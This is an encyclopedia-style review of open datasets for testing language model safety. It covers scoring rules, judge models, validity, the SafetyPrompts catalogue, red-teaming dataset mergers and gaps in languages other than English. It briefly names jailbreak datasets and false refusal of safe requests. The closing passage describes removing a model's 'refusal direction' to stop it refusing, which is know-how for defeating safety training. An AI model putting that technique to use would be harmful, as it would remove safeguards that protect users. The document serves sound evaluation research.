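# Reviews and audits of the open datasets used to test language model safety

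## What a safety dataset is and how one can be examined

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, questions or labelled texts that researchers use to test or improve the safety of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of such datasets by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, uses "safety" broadly to cover social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, flattery of the user, moral values and resistance to deliberate attack. An open dataset is one that anyone can download, usually from the code-sharing site GitHub or the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers also keep private test sets.

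When a company reports that its new model is safer than the last one, or a research group reports a training method that cuts harmful answers, the evidence is often a score on one or more open datasets. That score can mislead if the dataset has faults. Some questions may be marked with the wrong answer, the right answers may all be longer than the wrong ones, or one question may appear forty times in slightly different words. Researchers have started to check the datasets for such faults. Following a single test case from start to finish introduces most of the terms they use.

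### One item from prompt to score

Suppose a dataset tests whether chatbots help people break the house rules of shops and theatres. One item, or test case, is the prompt "How do I sneak a sandwich into a cinema that bans outside food?" The dataset's author has labelled it "rule-breaking", which means the right response is to refuse. A label is the recorded verdict on an item, and in other datasets it might be "harmful", "toxic" or "true".

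A tester sends the prompt to a model, which responds that it can't encourage breaking the cinema's rules, though most people just use a coat pocket. Whether that response counts as safe depends on the scoring rule. A crude rule, based on a search for stock refusal phrases, marks it safe because it contains "can't". A stricter rule uses a second language model, known as a judge, which is instructed to look for any usable help and marks the same response unsafe.

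The tester repeats this for every item and calculates the percentage of unsafe responses. If the dataset has 200 items and the judge marks 30 responses unsafe, the aggregate score is 15% unsafe. Many benchmarks report only this score. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer process, built for a consortium of companies and academics, with four steps from a model's responses to its overall grade. First, a judge model named LlamaGuard marks each response. The percentage of unsafe responses is then calculated for each of seven hazard categories, such as violent crimes and hate. Each percentage is converted to a grade on a five-point scale, mostly by comparison with a reference model. If the reference model gave unsafe responses to 5% of the cinema items, a model at 15% would get "moderate-high risk", the band for two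 to four times the reference. Finally, the worst of the seven grades becomes the overall grade.

A benchmark is a dataset together with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring what Matters* that a task and a metric together stand in for a phenomenon, such as harmlessness, that nobody can observe directly.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the parts of the scoring half as the judge model, the instructions it receives, the rubric, the scale and any worked examples. A tester can change each of these without changing the prompts. Among the five benchmarks the paper compares, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts some level of answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful detail. The coat-pocket response would fail under ForbiddenQuestions but might well pass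 under JailbreakBench, because mentioning a coat pocket adds little detail.

A benchmark that an institution means to maintain for years has still more parts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the full release that followed the MLCommons prototype, lists an assessment standard that defines hazards and violations, a set of prompts, an evaluator, a system for grading and reporting, and the infrastructure to run them. The rest of the system may amplify errors in prompts and labels, or cancel them out, before they affect a published score.

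### Item formats and the datasets that recur

Sentence completion is an old format in which the model continues an opening such as "The new neighbours turned out to be" and a classifier rates the continuation for toxicity. It suits models that predict the next words but have had no training in conversation.

An open chat prompt, like the sandwich question, is closer to how people use chatbots, but it is harder to score because the response can take any form. Some datasets of this kind contain jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. Others contain prompts that a model should answer, such as "How do I kill the lights in the living room?" This question is safe despite the word "kill", and a model that declines to answer it has made a false refusal.

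Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the scoring problem. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses them to measure social bias. Each item introduces two people, for instance a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and asks a question such as who was forgetful. The options are the older person, the younger person and some wording of "unknown". With no further information, "unknown" is correct. A second version of the item adds a sentence that gives the answer, which shows whether a model may still follow the stereotype when the text contradicts it. Each version also comes with the reverse question (who was not forgetful?), so that researchers can tell a stereotype from a general preference for one of the two groups. *BBQ* contains 58,492 items, made by filling 325 handwritten templates with different group names.

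The same questions can be used in two formats. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a false belief. In the main version, the model writes an answer and a person or a judge model rates whether it is true. In the multiple-choice version, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, and the score is the true answers' share of the total. If the true answers have a combined probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.06, the question's score is 0.03/0.09, or one third.

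In the paired format, each item contains two texts, one of which is better by the dataset's definition. For example, the question "How long does a goldfish remember things?" might come with the answers "months" and "three seconds". Researchers either ask the model to pick the better answer or check which answer it assigns a higher probability.

Datasets for content filters consist of comments or messages, each with a label. For example, "Your band ruins every party" might be labelled "insult", and "Your band played at my party" might be labelled "harmless". Developers use such text to train a filter or to test how often the filter's output matches the label, and neither use requires giving the text to a chatbot.

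Nine datasets come up again and again in research on the quality of safety data.

| Dataset | Format | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Open question or multiple choice | Testing whether a model repeats popular misconceptions |
| BBQ | Multiple choice | Testing whether a model falls back on stereotypes about social groups |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentence completion | Testing whether a model continues snippets of web text with toxic language |
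| ToxiGen | Labelled text, also sentence completion | Training and testing toxicity filters on machine-written statements about minority groups, and testing what models write after them |
| CrowS-Pairs | Paired sentences | Testing whether a model finds the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences more probable |
| XSTest | Open chat prompt | Testing for false refusal of safe requests that sound dangerous |
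| AdvBench | Open chat prompt | Testing whether a model obeys plainly harmful instructions, often with a jailbreak attached |
| HarmBench | Open chat prompt | Comparing attacks and defences on harmful requests of several kinds |
| HaluEval | Paired answers | Testing whether a model recognises an answer that contains invented facts |

### Reliability, construct validity and ecological validity

Reliability is the degree to which the same measurement, repeated, gives the same score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, use the engineer's word, precision, and name random seeds, the phrasing of prompts and the version of the judge among the things that disturb it. Imagine a test made of twenty questions that real cinema-goers typed into a chatbot, with an expert who reads each response against a sensible rubric. There is little to object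 to in the questions or the rubric. But chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and with twenty items each response is worth five percentage points. On Monday three responses are unsafe and on Tuesday six are, so the score has doubled and the model hasn't changed. (Strictly speaking, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats reliability as a precondition of validity. What survives in this example is the aim of the test, which an average over many runs would recover.)

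Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. A test can lack it even if the test is perfectly repeatable and uses real questions. For example, a test could use ten thousand genuine user prompts, with randomness switched off, and score the responses with the crude rule that searches for refusal phrases. It would produce the same score on every run while always counting the coat-pocket response as safe. A developer could improve the score by training the model to open every response with an apology. Yu and colleagues describe the general structure as a proxy of a proxy, in which an idea such as "harm" is turned into a set of prompts, the responses to those prompts are turned into a number, and the idea can be lost at either step.

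The validity of a test depends on the claim its scores are used to support, as well as on its data. In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that responds "No comment" to all 817 questions is perfectly truthful. They knew this and also scored informativeness. Using the truthfulness score alone as proof that a model gives people good information is a construct validity problem, which correcting the dataset would not fix.

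Ecological validity is the degree to which test items resemble what real users do. Bean and colleagues treat it as part of construct validity, but a test can measure what it claims to measure without resembling real use. For example, a BBQ-style score can be a consistent and accurate measure of whether a model picks stereotyped options in three-option questions. But very few people give a chatbot a short story and three options, and the score doesn't measure how the same model talks about older people in an ordinary conversation. Prompts written as chat messages can also be unrealistic. Vidgen and colleagues wrote their prompts to reflect plausible conversations but warned that the prompts' ecological validity could be quite low, because they had no reliable data on how harm from chatbots comes about.

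### Kinds of study and the questions they answer

Some studies examine datasets without reading the individual items. A catalogue lists datasets and records the same facts about each, such as size, language, format, author and licence. This shows which datasets exist and where there are gaps. A count of use shows which datasets matter in practice. To make one, researchers choose a list of models or leaderboards, read the release report for each model (the technical report, model card, system card or post that accompanies it), and count the datasets that appear. Neither method would reveal that a popular dataset is bad.

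A coded review examines the documentation in more depth. Reviewers read the paper behind each benchmark and fill in a fixed questionnaire, or codebook, which asks whether the paper defines what the benchmark measures, how the items were chosen, and whether the paper reports uncertainty. The answers show how common each practice is. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 conference articles, cut them to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model, and gave those to 29 experts, who kept and coded 445. A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This statistic is (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where p is the share of matching answers and k the number of options, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to matching answers about 76% of the time. Percentages from such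 reviews are approximate, and Yu and colleagues, who coded 210 safety benchmarks, call their own counts "indicative trends rather than precise measurements".

A relabelling study tests whether a dataset's labels are right. People check a sample of items against the dataset's own definition or against outside evidence, and count the label errors, meaning labels that are wrong by that definition. Lin and colleagues ran a small study of this kind on their own data. They gave an outside researcher 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and asked which answer was true. The method's weakness is that checkers can also be wrong, especially when they are in a hurry.

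There may be no fact that settles whether an item is "harmful", as there usually is for "true", so researchers use repeated rating, in which several people label the same items under the same instructions. This measures how much annotators disagree, and therefore how well a single recorded label represents everyone's judgment. It can't by itself distinguish carelessness from honest differences of opinion.

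Measuring the similarity between items helps show how much of a dataset is repetition. Software turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists pair by pair. Pairs above some similarity threshold count as near-duplicates, items that test almost the same thing in almost the same words. Near-duplicates can make a score less precise than the number of items suggests. A result of 15% on 200 independent items has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. If the 200 items are twenty questions in ten wordings each, and the wordings of each question succeed or fail together, the margin is closer to sixteen points. The threshold is a judgement call, because items with similar wording, such as "How do I open a locked door?" and "How do I open a locked door that isn't mine?", may deserve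 different labels.

A question-blind test checks a dataset for shortcuts, which are surface features, such as an option's length or the word "not", that predict the right answer without the ability the dataset is meant to measure. Researchers train a simple classifier on the answer options alone, with the questions removed, and see whether it can pick the correct options in items it wasn't trained on. They report the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct option above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well above that shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but doesn't show whether a particular language model uses it.

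Examining a dataset by hand is slow when it has tens of thousands of items. In an automated audit, a language model checks every item against a checklist (is the label right, is the question ambiguous, does the prompt fit its category?) and flags the suspicious ones. At best, this produces a good list of items for people to check. Estimating the dataset's error rate also requires people to check a sample of the flagged items for false alarms and a sample of the rest for misses.

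None of these methods shows that a published conclusion is wrong. Even a few bad labels can make a ranking of models misleading if they favour one model, but a dataset with many can still rank models correctly if the errors affect them all equally. To test the conclusion, researchers need to do a re-analysis in which they repair or remove the faulty items, rescore the original responses or rerun the models, and check whether the ranking or reported improvement holds.

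## Catalogues of safety datasets and the SafetyPrompts review

Before anyone can check safety datasets for faults, somebody has to find them. Röttger and colleagues did this for what they describe as a first systematic review of open safety datasets, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It covers 144 datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, and a website, SafetyPrompts.com, carries the same catalogue. (One of the 144, a Chinese dataset from 2023, is confusingly also named SafetyPrompts.)

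### How the authors built the catalogue

The SafetyPrompts review included only text datasets, so it excluded images, audio and anything made for models that handle pictures as well as words. It also excluded datasets aimed at code-writing models. Each dataset had to be publicly available to download from GitHub or Hugging Face and fit the review's broad definition of safety. It could be in any language, under any licence and in almost any format, as long as a tester could use its items as prompts for a model.

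Applying that definition to borderline datasets takes judgement. The SafetyPrompts review excluded datasets about factual accuracy unless they related directly to safety. It included TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, but HaluEval, which covers invented facts, is not among its 144 datasets.

The search had three stages. In January 2024 the authors launched the website with 44 datasets that they knew from earlier work. They then advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. Finally, they used snowballing, which added 49. They checked the paper behind each of the 95 datasets for references to other datasets, then did the same for every new one they found. Two authors reviewed each candidate, and the project's files list the rejected ones with reasons.

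The SafetyPrompts review records 23 fields for each dataset. These cover its purpose, the format, language and number of its items, who or what wrote them, where to download the dataset and under which licence, and who published it and where. A typical entry on the website describes HarmEval, a dataset from February 2025, as 550 unsafe questions and instructions in English, machine-written from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, with no licence specified.

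### Growth by year

An earlier version of the review covered 102 datasets, with a cutoff of March 1, 2024. Röttger and colleagues give yearly counts in both versions, and the counts look odd when compared.

| Year of publication | Earlier version (to March 1, 2024) | Published version (to December 17, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 15 | 16 |
| 2022 | 16 | 17 |
| 2023 | 47 | 43 |
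| 2024 | 15 | 59 |
| Total | 102 | 144 |

The catalogue grew by 42 datasets, but the count for 2023 fell by four. This is probably because the codebook defines the publication date as that of the most recent version, so a dataset that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in 2024 moves to 2024. For example, the earlier version of the review cites XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests as 2023 papers, and the website now dates them to 2024.

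Some of the 59 datasets dated to 2024 could already be downloaded in 2023, so the rise from 43 to 59 is partly an artefact of how the datasets were dated. The longer trend is much too large to explain this way. Only nine datasets date from 2020 or before, and the big increase came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Purposes and publishers

The SafetyPrompts review assigns each dataset one of five purposes. Broad safety is the largest group, with 53 datasets, such as HarmBench, that each cover several kinds of harm. Bias has 33, including BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. Narrow safety has 25 datasets that each cover one aspect of safety. SafeText, for example, tests common sense about physical danger. Value alignment has 23 datasets on moral and social views. The last 10, filed under "other", are mostly data for content filters and prompts from public contests in which players try to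 trick a chatbot.

The purposes of safety datasets have changed over time. The first two, from 2018, test for gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and 14 of the 25 datasets published up to 2021 are about bias. Anthropic and Meta advanced work on broad safety datasets in 2022. In 2024, 15 of the 59 new datasets were narrow in scope. Since August 2023, SafetyPrompts has recorded 13 datasets built specifically to get past a model's safety training.

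I would not lean hard on the exact split, since some assignments could easily have gone the other way.

The website lists RealToxicityPrompts under broad safety and ToxiGen under narrow safety, though both deal with toxic language. The total of 144 datasets would also be lower if it counted papers instead, because six of the datasets come from a single 2024 paper on safety training and four from a 2023 paper on test questions written by language models.

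Of the 144 datasets, 112 (78%) exist only for evaluation. Only six consist of examples of good conversations made for training, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that there is much more work on measuring safety than on improving it. That is true of open data, but the catalogue excludes companies' private training data, so these counts don't measure how the industry divides its effort.

The same limit applies to the figures on publishers. For 69 datasets, every author worked at a university or non-profit. Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI each had an author on 15 datasets, Berkeley on 14, and Meta, the most prolific company, on 13. These counts overlap because a dataset with authors from several institutions counts once for each. About a fifth of the datasets (32) were described only in a preprint or blog post, so they had not gone through traditional peer review.

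### The case against keyword search

Röttger and colleagues objected to starting from a fixed search query, which is the usual method for systematic reviews and lets other people repeat the search. Safety research moves fast, and a public website let them collect corrections while they worked. Keywords also suit the subject badly, because a search for "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returns thousands of results and still misses relevant datasets whose papers never mention safety.

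The website's list supports the second objection. It cites the paper for each of its 35 bias datasets, and none of the titles contains the word "safety".

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) looked for papers in three ways for a later review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*. A keyword query on Google Scholar in May 2025 returned about 2,500 results. They screened these page by page and stopped at page ten, when they were no longer finding new papers, with 43 relevant ones. They found 19 more through the references and supplementary materials of the SafetyPrompts review. An AI search tool suggested 75 papers, of which 10 looked relevant to at least one reviewer.

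The keyword search missed many papers that the catalogue led to, but it produced more than twice as many as the catalogue added, from perhaps the first hundred results. The comparison is rough, because Krasnodębska and colleagues wanted studies of multilingual safety in general and their search ran five months past the catalogue's cutoff. Still, it suggests that the two methods work better together than alone.

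Snowballing has a blind spot of its own. References only point backwards, so the method finds a dataset when a later paper in the catalogue cites it, and few papers have had time to cite a dataset that is three months old. The website has since added two datasets that the review missed, PHTest and PolygloToxicityPrompts, which it dates to September and October 2024. Snowballing can also pass over work that the papers already in the catalogue rarely cite. MultiJail, a multilingual set of jailbreak prompts, is on neither the review's list nor the website's, although Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, name it among the widely cited resources in their field. (The authors may have considered it and turned it down.)

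Over-representation is harder for outsiders to check, because none of the 23 fields records how the authors found a dataset. The people who answered posts on Twitter and Reddit were presumably users of those sites, and some probably had a dataset of their own to promote. The first 44 datasets came from what the authors already knew. Three of the four authors work at Bocconi University in Milan, which produced 11 datasets, more than any other institution outside the United States and compared with 5 from Oxford. Bocconi may simply have a very active group, but Röttger also co-wrote the paper that supplied six of the 144 datasets, which he was unlikely to overlook.

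How much missed datasets matter depends on the claim. The share of evaluation-only datasets would fall to half only if the search had missed 80 datasets made for other purposes, which is hard to believe. But a single missed dataset could refute a claim that no open dataset covers a particular harm or language.

### Gaps but not defects

Röttger and colleagues declined to judge the quality of the datasets, mainly because datasets serve different purposes, so their usefulness depends heavily on context. They did call for common quality standards.

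The SafetyPrompts review describes a check by two authors on whether each candidate dataset belonged in the catalogue. The catalogue has no field for whether anyone verified a dataset's labels, how many items are near-duplicates, or whether a shortcut gives away the answers. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a guide to tools for model developers, nevertheless says that SafetyPrompts.com has a basic review process to check "the quality and integrity of the datasets".

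Even the descriptive fields can mislead when one dataset borrows from another. The website lists SGBench, a set of 1,442 malicious prompts, as human-written, but also describes it as sampled from AdvBench and three other datasets, then expanded with templates and language models. AdvBench is itself largely machine-written. De Sá, de Senna and colleagues explain in *UnifiedBench* that a language model without safety training generated AdvBench's instructions from a few handwritten examples. More than half of the datasets from 2024 draw on older ones, so counting rows overstates the amount of independent material. Onuoha and colleagues found the same problem in multilingual data, where several nominally separate datasets were new annotations of the same raw text.

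The two gaps that the catalogue's authors stress most are languages other than English and prompts that resemble real use.

### SafetyPrompts.com since the cutoff

The authors planned to keep updating the website, but it has changed little. Röttger's *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* lists 149 datasets as of April 4, 2025, five more than the review. A copy of the site archived in November 2025 still showed that date. Two of the five additions are the overlooked datasets from autumn 2024. The other three, HarmEval and two bias datasets, date from February 2025.

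Röttger maintains the site himself from a Google Sheet and asks readers to report missing datasets by email or on Twitter. The site lists at least 59 datasets from 2024 but only three from 2025. This drop reflects how the site has been updated and is not evidence of a decline in the field. The catalogue therefore can't be used to test the review's prediction that 2025 would set another record. Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks for their review, published in January 2026, although they used a wider definition of safety.

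### Merging datasets instead of listing them

Another way to take stock of datasets is to combine them. *RedBench*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, combines 37 datasets used for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The combined dataset has 29,362 attack and refusal prompts, an average of about 790 per source, sorted into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. By comparison, 21 of the datasets in the SafetyPrompts catalogue have at least 100,000 items each.

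A catalogue can list two datasets under "broad safety" even if they define "harassment" differently. Anyone who merges them has to decide which category each item belongs in. RedBench names inconsistent risk categories as one of the main faults of existing datasets. Krasnodębska and colleagues found the same problem in multilingual data, where some papers assess a single category and one uses 44.

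De Sá and colleagues did a much smaller merger, of AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, that still required labelling by hand. AdvBench has no categories, the part of HarmBench they used has six, and JailbreakBench has ten. Two annotators read all 520 AdvBench instructions and assigned each to one of seven new categories. They removed HarmBench's "general harm" category because its items were grouped only by not fitting anywhere else.

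Merging datasets also exposes overlap. De Sá and colleagues dropped 20 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts because AdvBench or HarmBench already contained them. The overlap may be larger, since JailbreakBench labels 45 of the 100 as coming from AdvBench, HarmBench or the contest that preceded HarmBench. Some of the 25 of these that were kept could be reworded versions of prompts already in the merged set.

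Third, the datasets cover some harms thinly. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, used GPT-4 to sort the items of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and breaking into computer systems were heavily overrepresented, while self-harm and violations of personal privacy had little coverage. The researchers wanted only ten prompts per category, but many categories fell short after duplicates and poor items were removed, so they wrote new ones.

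Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used software to group the prompts of five open benchmarks by meaning, without setting categories in advance. They identified six main kinds of harm and found that the benchmarks emphasise different ones. For example, GretelAI focuses more on privacy and WildGuardMix more on self-harm. The groups are only moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.470. This score compares each prompt's average distance to others in its own group with its average distance to those in the nearest other group, and runs from 0 for overlapping groups to 1 for perfectly separate ones. Prompt length also differed a lot between the benchmarks, which may explain some of the pattern.

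Self-harm was scarce in the ten datasets behind SORRY-Bench but prominent in WildGuardMix, so whether a harm looks neglected depends on the datasets examined. It also depends on how the data are categorized. These four projects all aimed to compare or unify existing data, but they used 22, 7, 44 and 6 categories.

A merged dataset also inherits the faults and proportions of its sources. AdvBench supplies 520 of the 810 prompts in UnifiedBench, or 64%, so an average over the whole set would mostly reflect AdvBench. De Sá and colleagues avoided this in their tests by drawing ten prompts from each category. However, neither sampling evenly nor putting items into new categories checks whether their original labels were right.

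## How far the datasets cover languages other than English

Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues catalogued, 113 (78%) are in English only. Another 10 are in Chinese only, and one each is in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French only. The other 16 cover English and at least one more language. Most of the languages in the catalogue appear only in one dataset, which its makers translated automatically from English into 106 languages. The other 143 datasets cover 31 languages between them.

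Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025, all on work beyond English, and counted 111 languages in the datasets. Chinese appears most often (22 datasets), followed by French (19) and Italian (18). One dataset alone covers 107 languages, and languages such as Burmese and Tagalog appear only once. About 90% of the datasets include a language from the best-resourced of six classes, but only 8% include one from the lowest class, whose languages have almost no usable digital text. The review probably undercounts datasets made for one language because it excludes papers on a single language, though ten single-language datasets still appear in its figures.

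English was still dominant in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a newer catalogue of safety benchmarks from April 2026.

### Papers that never name their language

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted research papers instead of datasets. They searched for "safe" and "safety" in the abstracts of papers published from 2020 to 2024 at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic society for language technology. About 28% of the matches were irrelevant. They coded the nearly 300 papers in the review for language and topic, with agreement between coders of 0.80 to 0.96.

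English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers on other languages rose from 1 to 35. The language gap widened in absolute terms, from 5 papers to 83, but the ratio fell from 6:1 to about 3.4:1. The 2020 ratio means little because it is based on only one paper on other languages. There were about ten times as many papers on English as on Chinese.

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language studied, so readers have to work it out from the examples and can mistake a finding about English prompts for one about language models in general. The filter used to select papers misses relevant work that never mentions safety, as a keyword search for datasets does.

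Yong and colleagues also warn that an average across languages can hide the worst case. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. It describes RabakBench, a Singaporean dataset that covers Singlish (the local creole based on English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A content filter called WildGuard scored an F1 of 0.79 on the Singlish items and 0.02 on the Tamil ones. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and a perfect score is 1. The two scores average about 0.4, which hides how poorly the filter did on Tamil.

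### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing models, though it may have many speakers. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million native speakers and usually counts as low-resource.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews safety research on low-resource languages, with particular attention to Africa. The review followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. Searches of three databases returned about 1,500 papers, or 1,300 without duplicates. A script filtered these by keyword and date, leaving 242. The language model Claude Sonnet then screened those against the inclusion criteria and kept 70, which the authors narrowed to 50. The authors also checked the papers the model had rejected and found none they wanted to include.

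The review found that translation is still the main way to make datasets for languages other than English, and that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. Of the three African benchmarks it lists, UbuntuGuard tests compliance with locally grounded policies, Uhura tests truthfulness, and LSR tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The list leaves out AfriHate, which has about 75,000 hate-speech items in 15 African languages, perhaps because the search required a term such as "LLM" and people also collect hate speech to train ordinary classifiers.

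Translated data can miss dangers from local products, which an English dataset is unlikely to cover. In one study in the review, a researcher testing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in Hausa found that it described toxic local products as safe for people.

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, examined 27 safety benchmarks and, for comparison, 10 tests of general ability. Only 7 of the safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general tests. The general tests were chosen partly as models of good practice, so they are not a fair sample of the field. They do show that people can write test items in these languages, and that a lack of digital text is only part of the problem.

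Mustafa and Wu also found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks do not account for dialect or for code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence. That count depends on judgement, and when a second coder rescored a third of all the benchmarks, the two coders' scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, matched only 51% of the time.

### How translation damages an item

Suppose an English dataset labels a request for help hot-wiring a car "harmful", and a research team has the request translated and keeps the label.

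Translating a request may change how harmful it is. A language model used as the translator may refuse or soften the wording. SafetyBench, a bilingual test, switched to Baidu Translate after ChatGPT did both. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports frequent refusals and used Google Translate. Conventional translation software doesn't refuse but may misread slang, and human translators make mistakes too. In the multilingual dataset MultiJail, one translation of "hot-wire a car" means "warm a car", which makes the request harmless and its "harmful" label wrong.

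Accurate translations can also be unnatural, and translated prompts are often more formal than what people type into a chatbot. The guidelines for *IndicSafe* (2026) told translators to preserve tone and harmful intent, but made formal or neutral language the default. Formal prompts can make a model look safer than it is. In tests with IndoSafety, an Indonesian dataset, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in three regional languages.

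Sometimes the correct label depends on the country, which better translation can't fix. SafetyBench's makers dropped the "Sensitive Topics" category because the right answers to political questions differed systematically between Chinese and English. An item can also end up testing a different ability. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a prompt about Yoruba song lyrics turned out to measure whether the model could write Yoruba.

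### How much damage one study found

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured these problems in MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with human translations into nine languages. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language from 61 model configurations (models at particular settings), about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to judge them.

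To separate the possible causes of an unsafe response, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the probability of a safe response as

σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A mistranslation affects one prompt in one language, so it should raise or lower τ.

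Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in 66 more, or 11% in total. The 50 cases with the most extreme τ included six severe mistranslations, whereas the researchers would have expected about two poor translations by chance. One of the six was the car example, and another changed drugging a drink into stealing one.

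Bad translations made some items misleading, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across the whole dataset, so it accounted for little of the difference between languages. Cultural mismatch may explain some of the rest. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual problem in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a threat that sounded milder in their culture. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible contributor.

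Some of MultiJail's faults were already in the English prompts. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, though all are presented as adversarial. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Because each prompt was translated into nine languages, this one accounts for ten doubtful items in the dataset.

Machine translation can be very inaccurate. For LinguaSafe, a 12-language dataset, Mustafa and Wu report error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, which fell to 12% and 3% after a language model and human reviewers revised the text. But modern translation can also be good. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers gave 41 of 50 translated prompts the top score for fidelity. Checking every translation is safest. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, native speakers read all 440 translated prompts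 in each language and rewrote the inaccurate ones.

### A benchmark written in Taiwan

Checking a translated dataset can't add harms that were missing from the English original. In *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead started from harms that are common in Taiwan. Their benchmark, TS-Bench, has 400 human-curated prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half of them harmful. It covers scams, illegal financial advice, medical misinformation, gender discrimination, hatred of social groups and political manipulation.

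The harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. A fake security notice from the shopping site Shopee is paired with a genuine order confirmation, and a rumour that shrimp and lemon juice produce arsenic is paired with a message debunking it. Another harmful prompt calls someone who haggles over a small sum "so Hakka", which relies on the stereotype that the Hakka, a Han Chinese community, are stingy.

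Hsu and colleagues tested Granite Guardian 3.3, a general-purpose content filter from IBM. It had an F1 of 0.87 on AegisSafetyTest, an English benchmark, and 0.69 on TS-Bench. It scored only 0.18 on scams and 0.38 on illegal financial advice. A translated dataset would have missed these failures unless its English source contained similar messages.

The reason for the failures is less clear. The same filter scored a perfect 1.00 on political manipulation, which includes insults peculiar to Taiwan, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Scam messages are usually polite and contain nothing obviously harmful. The filter might miss them in English too, but the study's two English benchmarks mainly test for other things. A matched set of English scam messages would help settle the question. Each category also has only about 33 harmful items.

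IndoSafety adds seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia that are missing from the MLCommons list of hazards, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state philosophy.

Local datasets take a lot of work to build, and they can also be unrepresentative. AfriHate required more than 20 institutions. AraSafe, an Arabic dataset, collected prompts from native speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

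### Whether safety training carries over from English

English tests might be enough for the harms they cover if a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English also refused them in every other language. There is some evidence that refusal relies on a mechanism shared across languages. Researchers can stop a model from refusing by removing a pattern in its internal activity called the refusal direction. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that removing the direction identified with English prompts also worked in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The directions identified with Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no clear effect, even in those languages. So the model can have a general mechanism for refusal without using it reliably when the request is in Bashkir.

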